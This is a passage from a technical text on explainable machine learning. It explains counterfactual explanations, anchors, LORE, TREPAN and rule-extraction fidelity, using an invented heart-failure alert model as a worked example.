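Suppose a doctor asks for two counterfactuals for the invented patient, using the spread of 800 and Mothilal and colleagues' weights, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1. If one counterfactual lowers NT-proBNP to 2,000 and the other lowers it to 1,980, the determinant is 0.05 and the total is 0.33. If the second instead changes creatinine to 1.5, the determinant is 0.91 and the total is −0.34. Lower totals are better, so DiCE selects the more varied pair, even though the near-duplicates score better on distance alone.

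DiCE also lets the user set a permitted range for each feature and choose which features may change. A cardiologist would fix age and sex, and might exclude creatinine values that this patient could never reach. If she also fixes NT-proBNP, the only counterfactual left is the one that changes creatinine. If she allows only sodium to change, DiCE finds no counterfactual, because no sodium value cancels this alert. An empty result can therefore show that the permitted changes would not cancel the alert, provided the search was thorough enough.

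The original DiCE uses gradient descent, which follows the slope of the model's output. This works on neural networks but not on decision trees, whose output is flat except where it jumps. The random forest in the heart-failure prototype would have the same problem. The DiCE software now includes a genetic algorithm, which tries out many altered cases and recombines the best ones, so it needs only the model's outputs.

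A developer can check validity, the share of counterfactuals that change the model's output, by running the model on each one. Mothilal and colleagues did this for 500 cases from each of four datasets on income, lending and bail. Nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when it generated ten per case. Validity can be lower on clinical data. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), average validity was 100% on two lending datasets but between 68% and 99% on hospital triage data, depending on the setting. A live system should discard invalid counterfactuals before the doctor sees them.

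### True of the model, but only at one point

A valid counterfactual is true of the model because the program that generated it ran the model on the altered case, and the explanation gives the actual output. Anyone with access to the model can confirm this with a single run. LIME, by contrast, relies on a surrogate that may fit the model poorly.

For the invented patient, a counterfactual also gives different information from SHAP. With the standard background, SHAP ranked NT-proBNP above creatinine, but lowering either one is enough to cancel the alert. The SHAP ranking is based on an average over many combinations of values, whereas the counterfactual compares this patient with one altered version. The counterfactual's distances cannot replace a ranking of importance, because using a different spread reverses their order.

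The guarantee covers only the altered case that the program tested. A doctor who learns that a creatinine of 1.5 cancels the alert does not learn that a low sodium would bring it back. She also cannot conclude that the model ignores the features the counterfactual leaves unchanged. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the decision is independent of race, although one that changes race is evidence of dependence.

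Mothilal and colleagues estimated how much a person could learn about nearby cases from a few counterfactuals. To imitate a person's guesses, they used a simple classifier that gives each new case the output of the most similar example, with only the original case and the counterfactuals as examples. On the income data, with four counterfactuals and test cases close to the original, its F1 score for the counterfactual class was 0.44, against 0.19 for LIME. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms in one number, and a perfect score is 1. The four counterfactuals were therefore more useful than LIME's linear model in this test, but they left much of the neighbourhood unexplained. The test involved no people, and Mothilal and colleagues consider a behavioural study the real standard.

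"Even if" explanations, or semi-factuals, can fill part of the gap by describing a large change that leaves the output the same. For the invented patient, the alert would remain even if the sodium were 120 or 150. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, also name the feature that keeps the output the same. In their example, a customer who borrowed $20,000 learns that the bank would have lent him $65,000 because his credit score is good enough. People in their user studies preferred this longer version to the plain one. For the invented patient, the added feature would be the high creatinine, which keeps the alert on whatever the sodium is.

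### Five types of counterfactual

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, show that the word "counterfactual" covers five types of explanation. They define nine desirable properties, prove which can hold together, and derive the types from the possible combinations. The types divide mainly into necessary and sufficient reasons. A necessary reason is a value the patient has now, without which the output would be different. A sufficient reason is a set of new values that would change the output. Both can be global, for a whole class of outputs, or local, for one case. Local sufficient reasons have a stricter and a more permissive version.

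Nearly all existing programs produce the permissive local kind, which gives new values that would change the output for this patient if everything else stayed the same. In the invented model, this hides a difference between the two answers. An NT-proBNP of 2,000 or less rules out an alert for every patient. A creatinine of 1.5 or less also rules one out for this patient, but only because the patient's sodium is normal. A doctor who applies the creatinine answer to a patient with low sodium and high NT-proBNP will wrongly expect no alert.

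The stricter types are not always available. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can have all three of these properties: always returning an answer, listing only new values, and guaranteeing that those values change the output whatever the other features are. In one example, a patient with a high NT-proBNP, normal creatinine and normal sodium gets no alert. A high creatinine would trigger one, but only because the NT-proBNP is already high. An explanation that guaranteed an alert would have to list the high NT-proBNP, which is not a new value. Developers must therefore give up one of the three properties, and most methods omit the guarantee.

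### Many equally good answers

If the NT-proBNP spread is 400, both changes for the invented patient have a distance of 1.5, so the random starting point or the order of the features determines which one the program returns. Exact ties are rare, but near-ties are common in models with many features. A search can also stop at a local optimum, an answer that is better than those near it but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points, keep the best result, and suggest that the others can serve as additional explanations.

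The obvious remedy is to show several counterfactuals. This also limits the influence of developers, who could otherwise choose the one that makes the model look most sensible. But a long list takes time to read, and Mothilal and colleagues suggest it may cause choice overload. In their test with the simple classifier, most of the gain came from the first two counterfactuals. Two or three that change different features are a reasonable starting point for a clinical screen. As with LIME, developers can fix the random seed on a live system, and here they should also fix the tie-breaking rule.

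### Patients who cannot exist

The search treats features as independent, so it can return impossible combinations. Suppose again that the invented patient's record includes eGFR, a kidney value calculated from creatinine. The program lowers creatinine to 1.5 but leaves eGFR unchanged, because changing it would add distance without affecting the output. The two kidney values then contradict each other.

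In one example from real data, DiCE's counterfactuals for an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a low predicted income included a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Mothilal and colleagues also checked the counterfactuals that changed a person's education and found that more than a third were infeasible, mostly because the person gained a degree without getting older.

The simplest remedy is to keep each value within the range of the training data, as Wachter and colleagues did for a diabetes model. This prevents negative blood values but not two values that contradict each other. Mothilal and colleagues add rules supplied by the user, such as "more education requires a higher age", and discard counterfactuals that break them. For laboratory values, it is better to recalculate derived features, such as eGFR when creatinine changes. Other methods build knowledge of the data into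 the distance measure, which steers the search towards combinations that actually occur.

Some implausible counterfactuals are obvious only to a specialist. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) treats validity and clinical plausibility as separate tests of altered heart traces. Experts objected when a counterfactual that turned a normal trace into an infarction changed the chest leads in a way that did not fit the known location of the damage. They also found that some unexpected changes pointed to subtle features they might have missed, so implausible-looking counterfactuals are worth rechecking before they are discarded. In *UniCoMTE* (2025), another study of heart traces, some of the unhelpful counterfactuals contained flat or distorted stretches with no clinical meaning. The study stresses the need for reliable training data.

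### Answers on the boundary

Minimising distance produces counterfactuals at or very near the point where the model's output changes. Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals with a diabetes risk score of 0.5, and the ones they published all score 0.51. A small change to the model can make such counterfactuals wrong. If the developers retrain the invented model on new data and its NT-proBNP threshold moves from 2,000 to 1,900, the patient with an NT-proBNP of 2,000 now gets an alert, and the earlier explanation is false.

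Choosing a value beyond the threshold makes the counterfactual more robust. An NT-proBNP of 1,800 cancels the alert under both versions of the model, but the distance rises from 0.75 to 1.0. The doctor may also mistake 1,800 for the threshold, which a screen can prevent by showing the threshold next to the counterfactual.

DiCE's penalty falls to zero only when the model gives the desired outcome a probability of about 0.73, which leaves a margin above the 0.5 needed to change the class. An optional later step can use up this margin by undoing small changes to the patient's values for as long as the class stays changed. Mothilal and colleagues assume that the model does not change over time, so their tests do not cover retraining.

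A developer can test robustness by training the model several times on different samples of the data and counting how many versions agree with each counterfactual. The test should also cover small changes in the patient's measurements, since a second blood sample rarely gives the same values. If a counterfactual fails in many versions, a wider margin may make it hold. If it still fails, the model's behaviour near this patient is probably too uncertain to explain with one number.

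### From the model's output to the patient's health

The counterfactual "The model would not raise an alert if NT-proBNP were 1,800" describes how the model behaves. The search that produced it provides no evidence that the patient would be safer at that value. A treatment that lowered NT-proBNP without relieving the strain on the heart would cancel the alert but leave the patient just as ill.

The altered features can also affect others. If the patient's kidneys recovered, creatinine would fall, but NT-proBNP might fall as well, because the kidneys help to clear it. The counterfactual holds NT-proBNP constant, so it does not predict what the model would output after a successful treatment. To predict that, the developers need a causal model, which describes how a change in one feature affects the others and the disease itself. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual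 method* (2023) makes the same distinction, stressing that methods such as DiCE compute their answers from the trained model. It checks those answers against the causal counterfactuals developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models, arguing that they are very hard to build and that many uses, such as finding errors in the data, do not require them. If a creatinine of 1.5 would cancel the alert and the doctor suspects that the reading of 1.8 is wrong, she knows that a repeat test could change the advice. Wachter and colleagues accept that a medical professional choosing a treatment may need counterfactuals from an accurate causal model.

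This matters most when the counterfactual changes something that doctors can treat. Blood pressure and cholesterol dominate the counterfactuals for the Framingham score, and clinical trials provide separate evidence that treating them helps. A counterfactual for a marker without such evidence looks just as convincing. The on-screen wording should therefore name the model and avoid phrases such as "lower creatinine to 1.5", which read like a treatment goal.

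### Changes in terms that clinicians use

A valid and plausible counterfactual may still be hard for an expert to take in. In *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge*, Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues (2026) describe each feature in the terms the reader uses to think about it, such as "low", "medium" and "high", with gradual transitions between them. A change is perceptible if it alters this description. Their perceptibility score is the number of features whose description changes divided by the number whose value changes. They consider scores between 0 and 1 potentially deceptive, because the reader notices some of the required changes and misses the rest.

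Their variant of DiCE measures distance on a scale built from this vocabulary instead of on the raw values. On a real dataset, its answers were perceptible but still close to the original case, varied and limited to few features. However, the approach can conflict with precision. If a cardiologist calls every NT-proBNP between 1,500 and 3,000 "raised", a fall from 2,600 to 2,000 is imperceptible in her terms. A perceptible answer has to go below 1,500, at a distance of almost 1.4, and does not show that the model's threshold is 2,000.

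Grouping features is another way to match clinical thinking. Chukwu (2026), in *Adaptive Group-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Time-Series Rehabilitation Data*, applies this to data from movement sensors worn during exercises. Clinicians think about these movements in terms of muscle groups and joints, but most methods change individual sensor channels and scatter the changes across the body. Ranking the groups by Shapley values kept the counterfactuals valid but did not limit how many groups changed. Chukwu then gave each group a trainable gate, optimised together with the signal changes. The resulting counterfactuals were short and pointed to specific muscle groups. In tabular data, a "kidney function" group could hold creatinine and eGFR, so that the expert reads one change instead of two.

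### Explanation cards

Readers also draw conclusions that go beyond the counterfactual itself. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, illustrate this with a 32-year-old loan applicant who has $4,000 in her account and learns that $14,000 would have been enough. She plans to earn more, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan depends on assumptions that the counterfactual does not support:

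- **Monotonicity:** going further in the same direction is also fine, so $16,000 would work if $14,000 does.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** the answer still holds if other features change a little, such as her age.
- **Stability around the input:** the same change works for similar applicants. She may assume this as well, although her own plan does not require it.

All three hold if a smooth, simple boundary separates approvals from refusals. A complex model can have a jagged boundary with small pockets of approval. Günther and colleagues show this for a random forest that predicts income, where a person who works more hours than the counterfactual suggests loses the favourable output. The applicant cannot tell from the counterfactual which kind of model the bank uses.

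They also prove that if the model can be any continuous function, a counterfactual without either kind of stability gives no information about how the model behaves on other cases. Monotonicity alone does not help. A counterfactual with at least one kind of stability is informative, but the stable region may be tiny, so the reader needs to know its size.

An explanation card gives this information in plain language. The example uses German credit data, with amounts in Deutschmarks (DM), and is for an applicant whom a decision tree refused a loan. The advice on the card is to open a savings account and save 100 DM. This holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and housing and other credits make no difference. Changes in other features, such as job or number of dependants, may alter the decision. The same advice applies to similar applicants under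 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings. The condition about the checking account is odd enough to make a loan officer question the model, and an ordinary counterfactual would not have revealed it.

For the invented patient, an NT-proBNP of exactly 2,000 is unstable under both definitions, which is another reason to avoid answers on the boundary. A value of 2,001 brings the alert back, and the same reduction of 600 fails for a patient who starts at 2,601. Answers with a margin are stable under both definitions, and a card could describe them as follows.

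| | NT-proBNP of 1,800 | Creatinine of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, with spreads of 800 and 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| The alert stays off as long as | NT-proBNP is at most 2,000 | creatinine is at most 1.5 and sodium is at least 135 |
| The same reduction works for other patients with an alert if | their NT-proBNP is at most 2,800 | their creatinine is at most 1.9 and their sodium is at least 135 |

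The middle row contains what the plain counterfactual left out, namely that the creatinine answer depends on the sodium.

Günther and colleagues read the stable regions directly from the branches of a single decision tree. In forests and boosted trees, the regions are smaller and harder to compute. A developer could sample cases around the answer instead, but sampling can miss a small pocket where the output changes back. Günther and colleagues have not yet run user studies to test whether the cards reduce misreadings.

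## Extracting rules for one case or for the whole model

An explanation card combines a counterfactual with the conditions under which it holds. An extracted rule consists of such conditions and the output the model gives when they are met. One rule for the invented patient is "if NT-proBNP is above 2,000 and creatinine is above 1.5, the model raises an alert".

An anchor is a single rule that is enough to determine the model's output for one case. LORE and AraucanaXAI fit a small decision tree around the case and extract rules from it. TREPAN and other global surrogates build one tree or rule set for all cases.

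### Anchors

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) addressed a weakness of their earlier method, LIME. Readers cannot tell which other cases LIME's weights apply to. An anchor applies to every case that meets its conditions and to no others.

An anchor's precision is the share of cases meeting its conditions that receive the same model output as the patient. Its coverage is the share of all cases that meet those conditions.

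$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(z\mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{cov}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(z)}\bigl[A(z)\bigr]$$

Here *A* is the rule, and *A*(*z*) equals 1 if case *z* meets all its conditions. *D* is the distribution from which the program draws cases, and *D*(*z* | *A*) is that distribution limited to cases that meet the rule. The patient *x* must also meet the rule.

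The program looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those that are precise enough. It can only estimate precision from samples, so it requires that precision reach a threshold τ with high probability:

$$\max_{A}\;\mathrm{cov}(A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\bigl(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\tau\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. If every sampled case that meets a rule gives an alert, 59 samples are enough for this confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A rule with a true precision of 0.96 needs more than a thousand samples because 0.96 is so close to the threshold.

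The table lists every rule that the invented patient meets, with the standard background in which each condition holds half the time.

| Conditions in the rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.375 | 1 |
| high NT-proBNP | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| high creatinine | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| normal sodium | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| high NT-proBNP, high creatinine | 1 | 0.25 |
| high NT-proBNP, normal sodium | 0.5 | 0.25 |
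| high creatinine, normal sodium | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| all three | 1 | 0.125 |

The precision column lists the same expected outputs that are used to compute the patient's SHAP values. SHAP averages the differences between these numbers, while the anchor method searches for a rule with a precision close to 1.

With many features, the program cannot check every rule, so it adds one condition at a time.

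1. It starts with the empty rule, which covers everyone.
2. It forms one candidate for each further condition that the patient meets.
3. It samples cases that meet each candidate, runs the model on them and keeps the most precise candidate. An algorithm called KL-LUCB decides where to spend the samples. It keeps sampling the leader and its closest rival until their confidence intervals separate, give or take a small tolerance.
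4. If the rule reaches the threshold with the required confidence, the search ends. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

For the invented patient, the first round compares precisions of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 and picks high NT-proBNP. In the second round, adding high creatinine gives a precision of 1 and adding normal sodium gives 0.5. The search stops at "high NT-proBNP and high creatinine", which covers a quarter of cases.

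A search that keeps only one rule cannot undo a bad early choice. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore carry the ten best candidates through each round (a beam search) and return the anchor with the largest coverage. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), a study of anchors for text, points out that the default version of the software minimises the number of conditions instead. Short rules usually cover more cases, and an earlier version of the method, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), used rule length to estimate the reader's effort.

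On real data, one anchor often covers few cases. Ribeiro and colleagues tested three types of model on data about income, re-arrest and loans. Average coverage ranged from 1.1% for a neural network predicting re-arrest to 28.6% for a logistic regression on the loans. They suggest showing a set of anchors that overlap as little as possible, and ten of these covered about half the cases for one model. In *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024), anchors had relatively high coverage for single trees and random forests but not for LightGBM, a boosted-tree model that developers often use on tabular data.

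Rules extracted from health records can be broader. *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021) shows an anchor for a predicted death with a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.22. Its only condition is "M Best = 1b", apparently a cancer-staging code, so the screen would need to show what it means.

Anchors are longest for borderline cases. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, the model gave a man a 57% chance of having a high income, and the anchor needed nine of his twelve features. A reader learns little from such a rule except that the case is close to the decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME's weights may be more useful in such cases.

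### How sampling changes the anchor

Precision and coverage depend on the cases that the program samples, so the same patient and model can have different anchors. In the heart-failure clinic from the SHAP comparison, 90% of patients have a high NT-proBNP. If the clinic becomes more selective and the share rises to 97%, "high creatinine" alone has a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.5. Adding high NT-proBNP raises the precision to 1 but lowers the coverage to 0.485. Among rules that are precise enough, the program picks the one with the highest coverage, so it returns "if creatinine is above 1.5, alert".

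This anchor omits NT-proBNP, even though an alert requires a high value. It is accurate in the clinic, but on a ward where only half the patients have a high NT-proBNP, it would be right half the time. A doctor who reads the rule needs to know which patients it was tested on.

The clinic's anchors can also contradict each other. For a patient with an NT-proBNP of 1,500, the anchor is "if NT-proBNP is 2,000 or less, no alert". If the same patient has a creatinine of 1.8, the rule "if creatinine is above 1.5, alert" applies as well. Ribeiro and colleagues expect such conflicts to be rare and recommend warning the user, investigating and possibly raising the precision threshold. At a threshold of 0.98, the creatinine rule no longer qualifies as an anchor, so the conflict disappears.

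Correlated features raise the same choice as in SHAP. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues hold the rule's features fixed and fill in the rest of the row from a real record. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines precision over the cases that meet the rule. Suppose a model flags every patient with a high NT-proBNP and no one else. Half of all patients have a high NT-proBNP, but 90% of those with a high creatinine do. The rule "high creatinine" has a precision of 0.5 by the first definition and 0.9 by the second. The first definition is again better for checking the model, and the second better predicts the model's output for the next patient with a high creatinine.

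Anchors also need bins for continuous features. The Alan Turing Institute warns that binning can lose important detail and create arbitrary thresholds. If the bins are quartiles and each condition is limited to one quartile, the invented patient's anchor still has a precision of 1 but covers one case in 16 instead of one in four.

If a bin contains the model's threshold, there may be no anchor. In the LIME example from the clinic, the lowest NT-proBNP bin reached 3,000, and only about 60% of the samples in it exceeded 2,000. A rule that names the patient's bin for every feature then has a precision of about 0.6, far below 0.95. As Ribeiro and colleagues note, fixing the patient's exact values would always give a valid anchor, but it would apply to hardly anyone else.

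This sampling took Ribeiro and colleagues between a few seconds and a few minutes per explanation, but Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *MAnchors*, report that some settings take hours. Their program stores short, imprecise rules from earlier cases. For a new case, it retrieves the rule of a similar one, swaps in the new case's features and adds conditions until the rule is precise enough. This made explanations of a language model almost nine times faster. Querying a small model on tabular data takes far less computation, so a hospital using one may not need this method.

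### LORE and AraucanaXAI

An anchor gives the conditions that are enough for an alert, but not the changes that would cancel it. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE, which returns a rule for the actual output together with rules for the opposite output.

LORE starts by generating artificial cases near the patient with a genetic algorithm. The program makes copies of the patient, mixes their values, changes some at random and keeps the cases that score best on a fitness function:

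$$\mathrm{fitness}(z)=\mathbf{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}+\bigl(1-d(x,z)\bigr)-\mathbf{1}_{z=x}$$

The first term rewards cases with the same output as the patient, the second rewards closeness to the patient, and the third penalises exact copies. A second run rewards cases with the opposite output instead. Each run lasts ten generations. The program then combines the two groups, usually into 1,000 cases, and fits a decision tree to the black box's outputs for them. Half the cases are meant to come from each side of the boundary, so the tree has enough examples of both outputs even when one is rare.

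The patient's path through the tree becomes the rule. The program then looks at all paths to the opposite output and keeps those with the fewest conditions that the patient fails. For the invented patient, a tree that reproduces the model exactly could give this explanation:

- **Rule:** if NT-proBNP is above 2,000 and creatinine is above 1.5, alert.
- **Counterfactual rule:** if NT-proBNP is 2,000 or less, no alert.
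- **Counterfactual rule:** if NT-proBNP is above 2,000, creatinine is 1.5 or less and sodium is at least 135, no alert.

The patient fails one condition in each counterfactual rule. The last rule includes the same sodium condition as the explanation card.

Tree paths can also contain unnecessary conditions. Below the NT-proBNP split, a tree could test sodium before creatinine and still match the model perfectly. The patient's rule would then read "NT-proBNP above 2,000, sodium at least 135 and creatinine above 1.5". A cardiologist might conclude that a normal sodium supports the alert, although the model would still raise the alert if sodium were low. A developer can remove each condition in turn and keep the shorter rule if its precision does not fall.

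Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on data about income, re-offending and credit, with three types of black box. In their comparison of ways to generate the nearby cases, LORE's tree matched the black box's output for the explained case 96% of the time. In the other 4%, the tree explains an output that the black box did not give, so the system should discard the explanation. The counterfactual rules were much less reliable. When the program changed a case just enough to satisfy one of them, the black box gave the predicted output only 59% of the time. A live system should therefore run the black box on every altered case, as with DiCE.

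LORE's rules also vary between runs because its genetic algorithm is random. For a neural network on the credit data, the features in ten repeated rules had an average Jaccard index of 0.69, compared with 0.53 for anchors.

AraucanaXAI uses a similar approach. It fits a classification and regression tree (CART) locally to explain one prediction of a complex model, according to *CORTEX* (Kopanja, Savić and Longo, 2025). Unlike LIME's linear surrogate, a tree can follow a boundary with corners, such as the one in the invented model. *CORTEX* cites a comparison in which AraucanaXAI had higher fidelity than LIME and SHAP and handled non-linear boundaries better.

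*ReasonX* (2026) is newer software that makes such trees easier to query. It can fit a tree to a black box's outputs around one case or across a whole dataset. Answers from a tree fitted around one case are valid only for that case.

### TREPAN and surrogates for the whole model

A global surrogate covers every case, so an auditor or a head of department can read it before the system is used on patients. *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, an early method that is still widely used. Craven and Shavlik developed it for neural networks, but it needs only a model's outputs, so it also works with other black boxes.

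TREPAN replaces the training cases' true labels with the network's outputs, then grows a decision tree on the new labels. Ordinary tree learners run short of data in the lower branches because few training cases reach them. TREPAN can generate more cases that meet all the conditions on a branch and label them with the network. Craven and Shavlik had it consider at least 1,000 cases before choosing each split. Because it draws each feature separately, it can produce patients with impossible combinations of features, as can other methods that sample this way.

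The program always expands the branch where it can gain the most fidelity. It scores each branch *n* by

$$\mathrm{score}(n)=\mathrm{reach}(n)\times\bigl(1-\mathrm{fidelity}(n)\bigr)$$

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the branch and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree. For the invented model, a tree with no splits outputs "no alert" for everyone and has a score of 0.375. Suppose the program first splits on NT-proBNP. The low branch is always right and scores 0. The high branch receives half the cases and outputs "alert", which is right for three quarters of them, so it scores 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The program works on that branch next.

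A split in TREPAN can require at least *m* of *n* conditions to hold. A tree can test for "at least one of high creatinine and low sodium" with one such split, but would need two ordinary splits. Doctors know this format from diagnostic criteria that require, say, two of three findings.

A branch stops growing when nearly all its cases have the same output. A limit on the number of splits, 15 in Craven and Shavlik's tests, keeps the whole tree readable. Many other tree learners grow a large tree and then prune it, removing branches that make it longer but add little or no agreement with the model. If a tree for the invented model split its alert branch again at a creatinine of 2.5, both new branches would give alerts, so pruning would merge them.

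The last step is to measure fidelity on cases that the program did not use to grow the tree. TREPAN's trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases in four datasets. On heart disease data from 303 patients, agreement was 94.1%, so the tree and the network gave different outputs for about 18 patients.

### Fidelity by class

A single percentage can hide which cases the rules get wrong. The table compares four rule sets with the invented model on its eight equally likely profiles. The model produces an alert for three of them. Each rule set outputs "no alert" when none of its rules applies.

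| Rule set | Conditions | Overall agreement | On the 3 alerts | On the 5 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never alert | 0 | 62.5% | 0% | 100% |
| high NT-proBNP | 1 | 87.5% | 100% | 80% |
| high NT-proBNP and high creatinine | 2 | 87.5% | 67% | 100% |
| high NT-proBNP and high creatinine, or high NT-proBNP and low sodium | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The middle two rule sets have the same overall fidelity but make opposite errors. One predicts an alert that the model would not raise, and the other misses the alert for patients with high NT-proBNP, normal creatinine and low sodium.

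The problem is worse when alerts are rare. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, 100 have a high NT-proBNP and 50 of those also meet one of the other conditions. The model then raises an alert for 5% of patients.

| Rule | Overall agreement | On the 50 alerts | On the 950 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| never alert | 95% | 0% | 100% |
| high NT-proBNP means alert | 95% | 100% | 94.7% |

A developer who reported only overall fidelity could not distinguish a useful rule from one that explains no alerts. Fraud analysts face the same problem because fraud is usually rare. A report on extracted rules should therefore give fidelity separately for each output, as well as the precision of each output a rule predicts. Here, that precision is only 50% for the second rule.

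CORTEX, the method of Kopanja and colleagues, addresses this imbalance while the tree is growing. Each type of error has a cost, and each final branch gets the output with the lowest total cost. By default, the cost of mislabelling a case from class *i* as class *j* is

$$C_{ij}=\frac{N_i+N_j}{N_i}$$

where *N* is the number of cases in a class. With 50 alerts and 950 other cases, a missed alert costs 20 and a false one about 1.05. A branch therefore outputs "alert" as soon as alerts make up more than 5% of its cases. This protects the rare class, but it can lower overall fidelity by announcing many alerts that the model would not raise. The costs need adjusting if the surrogate is meant to copy the model as closely as possible.

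### Short rules and what they hide

In the first table above, each gain in fidelity requires at least one extra condition. The same trade-off occurs on a larger scale with real models. On the re-offending data, Guidotti and colleagues fitted a single 12-level tree for all cases, and it matched the black box on 90% of the cases to be explained. LORE's local trees averaged fewer than five levels and matched it on 94%. A local tree can be shorter because it copies less of the model, but the reader needs a new tree for every case.

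Kopanja and colleagues compared six rule extraction methods on eight datasets, repeating each run 100 times. The tree-based methods had the highest fidelity. CORTEX produced fewer and shorter rules than most of the others, averaging 12 rules with four conditions each on credit data, but its rules were more sensitive to small changes in the data than those of the other tree-based methods. REFNE, which allows at most three features per rule, left some cases without any rule. Completeness, the share of cases that at least one rule covers, is worth reporting with fidelity because a method can look precise by producing no rules for difficult cases.

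Even when a short rule is complete in this sense, a reader may think it describes everything the model does. A cardiologist who reads "high NT-proBNP and high creatinine means alert" may infer that a patient with normal creatinine will not trigger an alert. The rule is correct, but low sodium can also lead to an alert. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that simple models that imitate the whole model are especially risky, because readers cannot tell where the imitation is faithful. An anchor at least has a clear boundary, provided the reader understands that the model may do anything outside it. The screen can help by stating that other combinations also lead to an alert.

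Rules also make the model look more abrupt than it may be. The invented model does switch at 2,000, but the risk in the heart-failure prototype changes with the blood values and triggers an alert when it passes 67%. A rule extracted from such a system might give 2,100 as the NT-proBNP threshold. Two patients with values of 2,090 and 2,110 would then fall on different sides of the threshold, although their risks might be 66.8% and 67.2%. Showing the model's score next to the rule lets the doctor see how similar their risks are.

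Sometimes the extraction method can place a rule's thresholds exactly at the model's own boundaries. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval*, Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues (2025) extract rules from a model that predicts arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. The model consists of a special type of neural network whose boundaries lie at known values of single features, so the extraction algorithm can use these values as thresholds. The algorithm builds a rule for each training case by adding the condition that most improves agreement with the networks. It then selects a subset of these rules that covers every training case.

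Umbrico and colleagues obtained 301 rules. In a small study with 30 participants, the raw rules for individual patients scored lower for interpretability and usefulness than a list or chart of weighted factors, similar to a SHAP chart, computed from the same rules.

### Using a rule model from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that rules that reproduced a model perfectly would make the original model unnecessary, while imperfect rules are wrong for some patients and the doctor does not know which. She concluded that developers should use models that people can read directly, such as short rule lists and point scores. The explanation is then the model itself, so its fidelity is 100% by design. In her view, it is often a myth that such models are less accurate on tabular data with meaningful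 features.

The invented model supports her case because a hospital could use its two rules directly, without choosing kernels, backgrounds or sampling schemes.

Rule models are sometimes less accurate than black boxes. Ribeiro and colleagues argued in 2018 that they are unsuitable for most text and image tasks and not accurate enough for some others. In Craven and Shavlik's results on tabular heart disease data, the neural network was right for 84.5% of test cases and a conventional decision tree for 71.0%. But the dataset was small and the tree learner dates from 1993, so the result is weak evidence about current rule learners. Developers can settle the question for their own data by training a good rule model and comparing it with the black box on the same test cases.

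Another objection is that a model made of rules may still be unreadable. Craven and Shavlik's conventional tree for one DNA dataset had 155 splits. The 301 rules for arm swelling are a clinical example. Legal experts in *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) found post-hoc explanations of credit decisions hard to understand, but the paper points out that formally interpretable models can also be too complex for lay users. Rudin's argument therefore applies only to models short enough for the expert to read.

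A clinic that buys a scoring system from a supplier usually cannot replace the model inside it, so post-hoc rules may be the only rules it can get.

Extraction can produce the readable model that Rudin asks for. In the heart disease data, TREPAN's tree was right for 81.8% of test cases, which was 2.7 percentage points below the network but much better than the tree trained directly on the patients' true labels. It had about 12 splits on average. A hospital that accepted the lower accuracy could replace the network with the tree. It would then need to check only how often the tree is right about patients, not how often it agrees with the network.

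## Comparing the methods on fidelity and stability

TREPAN's tree agreed with its neural network on 94.1% of heart disease cases, LORE's trees matched the black box on 96% of explained cases, and the SHAP values from TreeExplainer always add up to the model's output. These results can't be used to rank the methods, because each measures something different. Stability is easier to compare, because a developer can test each method by comparing its own explanations with each other.

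### Why one fidelity score cannot rank the methods

For SHAP, the fidelity check is additive reconstruction, which requires the base value and the feature attributions to add up to the model's output. For LIME, it is how well the surrogate fits the model near the case being explained. A counterfactual is faithful if it is valid, meaning that the model gives the other output for the changed input. For extracted rules, the measure is precision or agreement with the model.

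A poor explanation can get a perfect score on any of these measures. The invented patient's SHAP values add up to 1, but so would the values in a chart that gave the whole 0.625 to sodium. A counterfactual that replaces every value with a healthy person's is valid. A rule that repeats the patient's exact values has a precision of 1. LIME's R-squared approaches 1 if the kernel is so narrow that only patients with a single changed feature count. A good score is therefore only a minimum requirement, and the table shows what can still be wrong.

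| Method | Fitting measure | Characteristic failure | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Base value plus feature numbers equals the output | The total is right, but its division depends on a hidden choice | The bars change order with another background or another treatment of correlated features |
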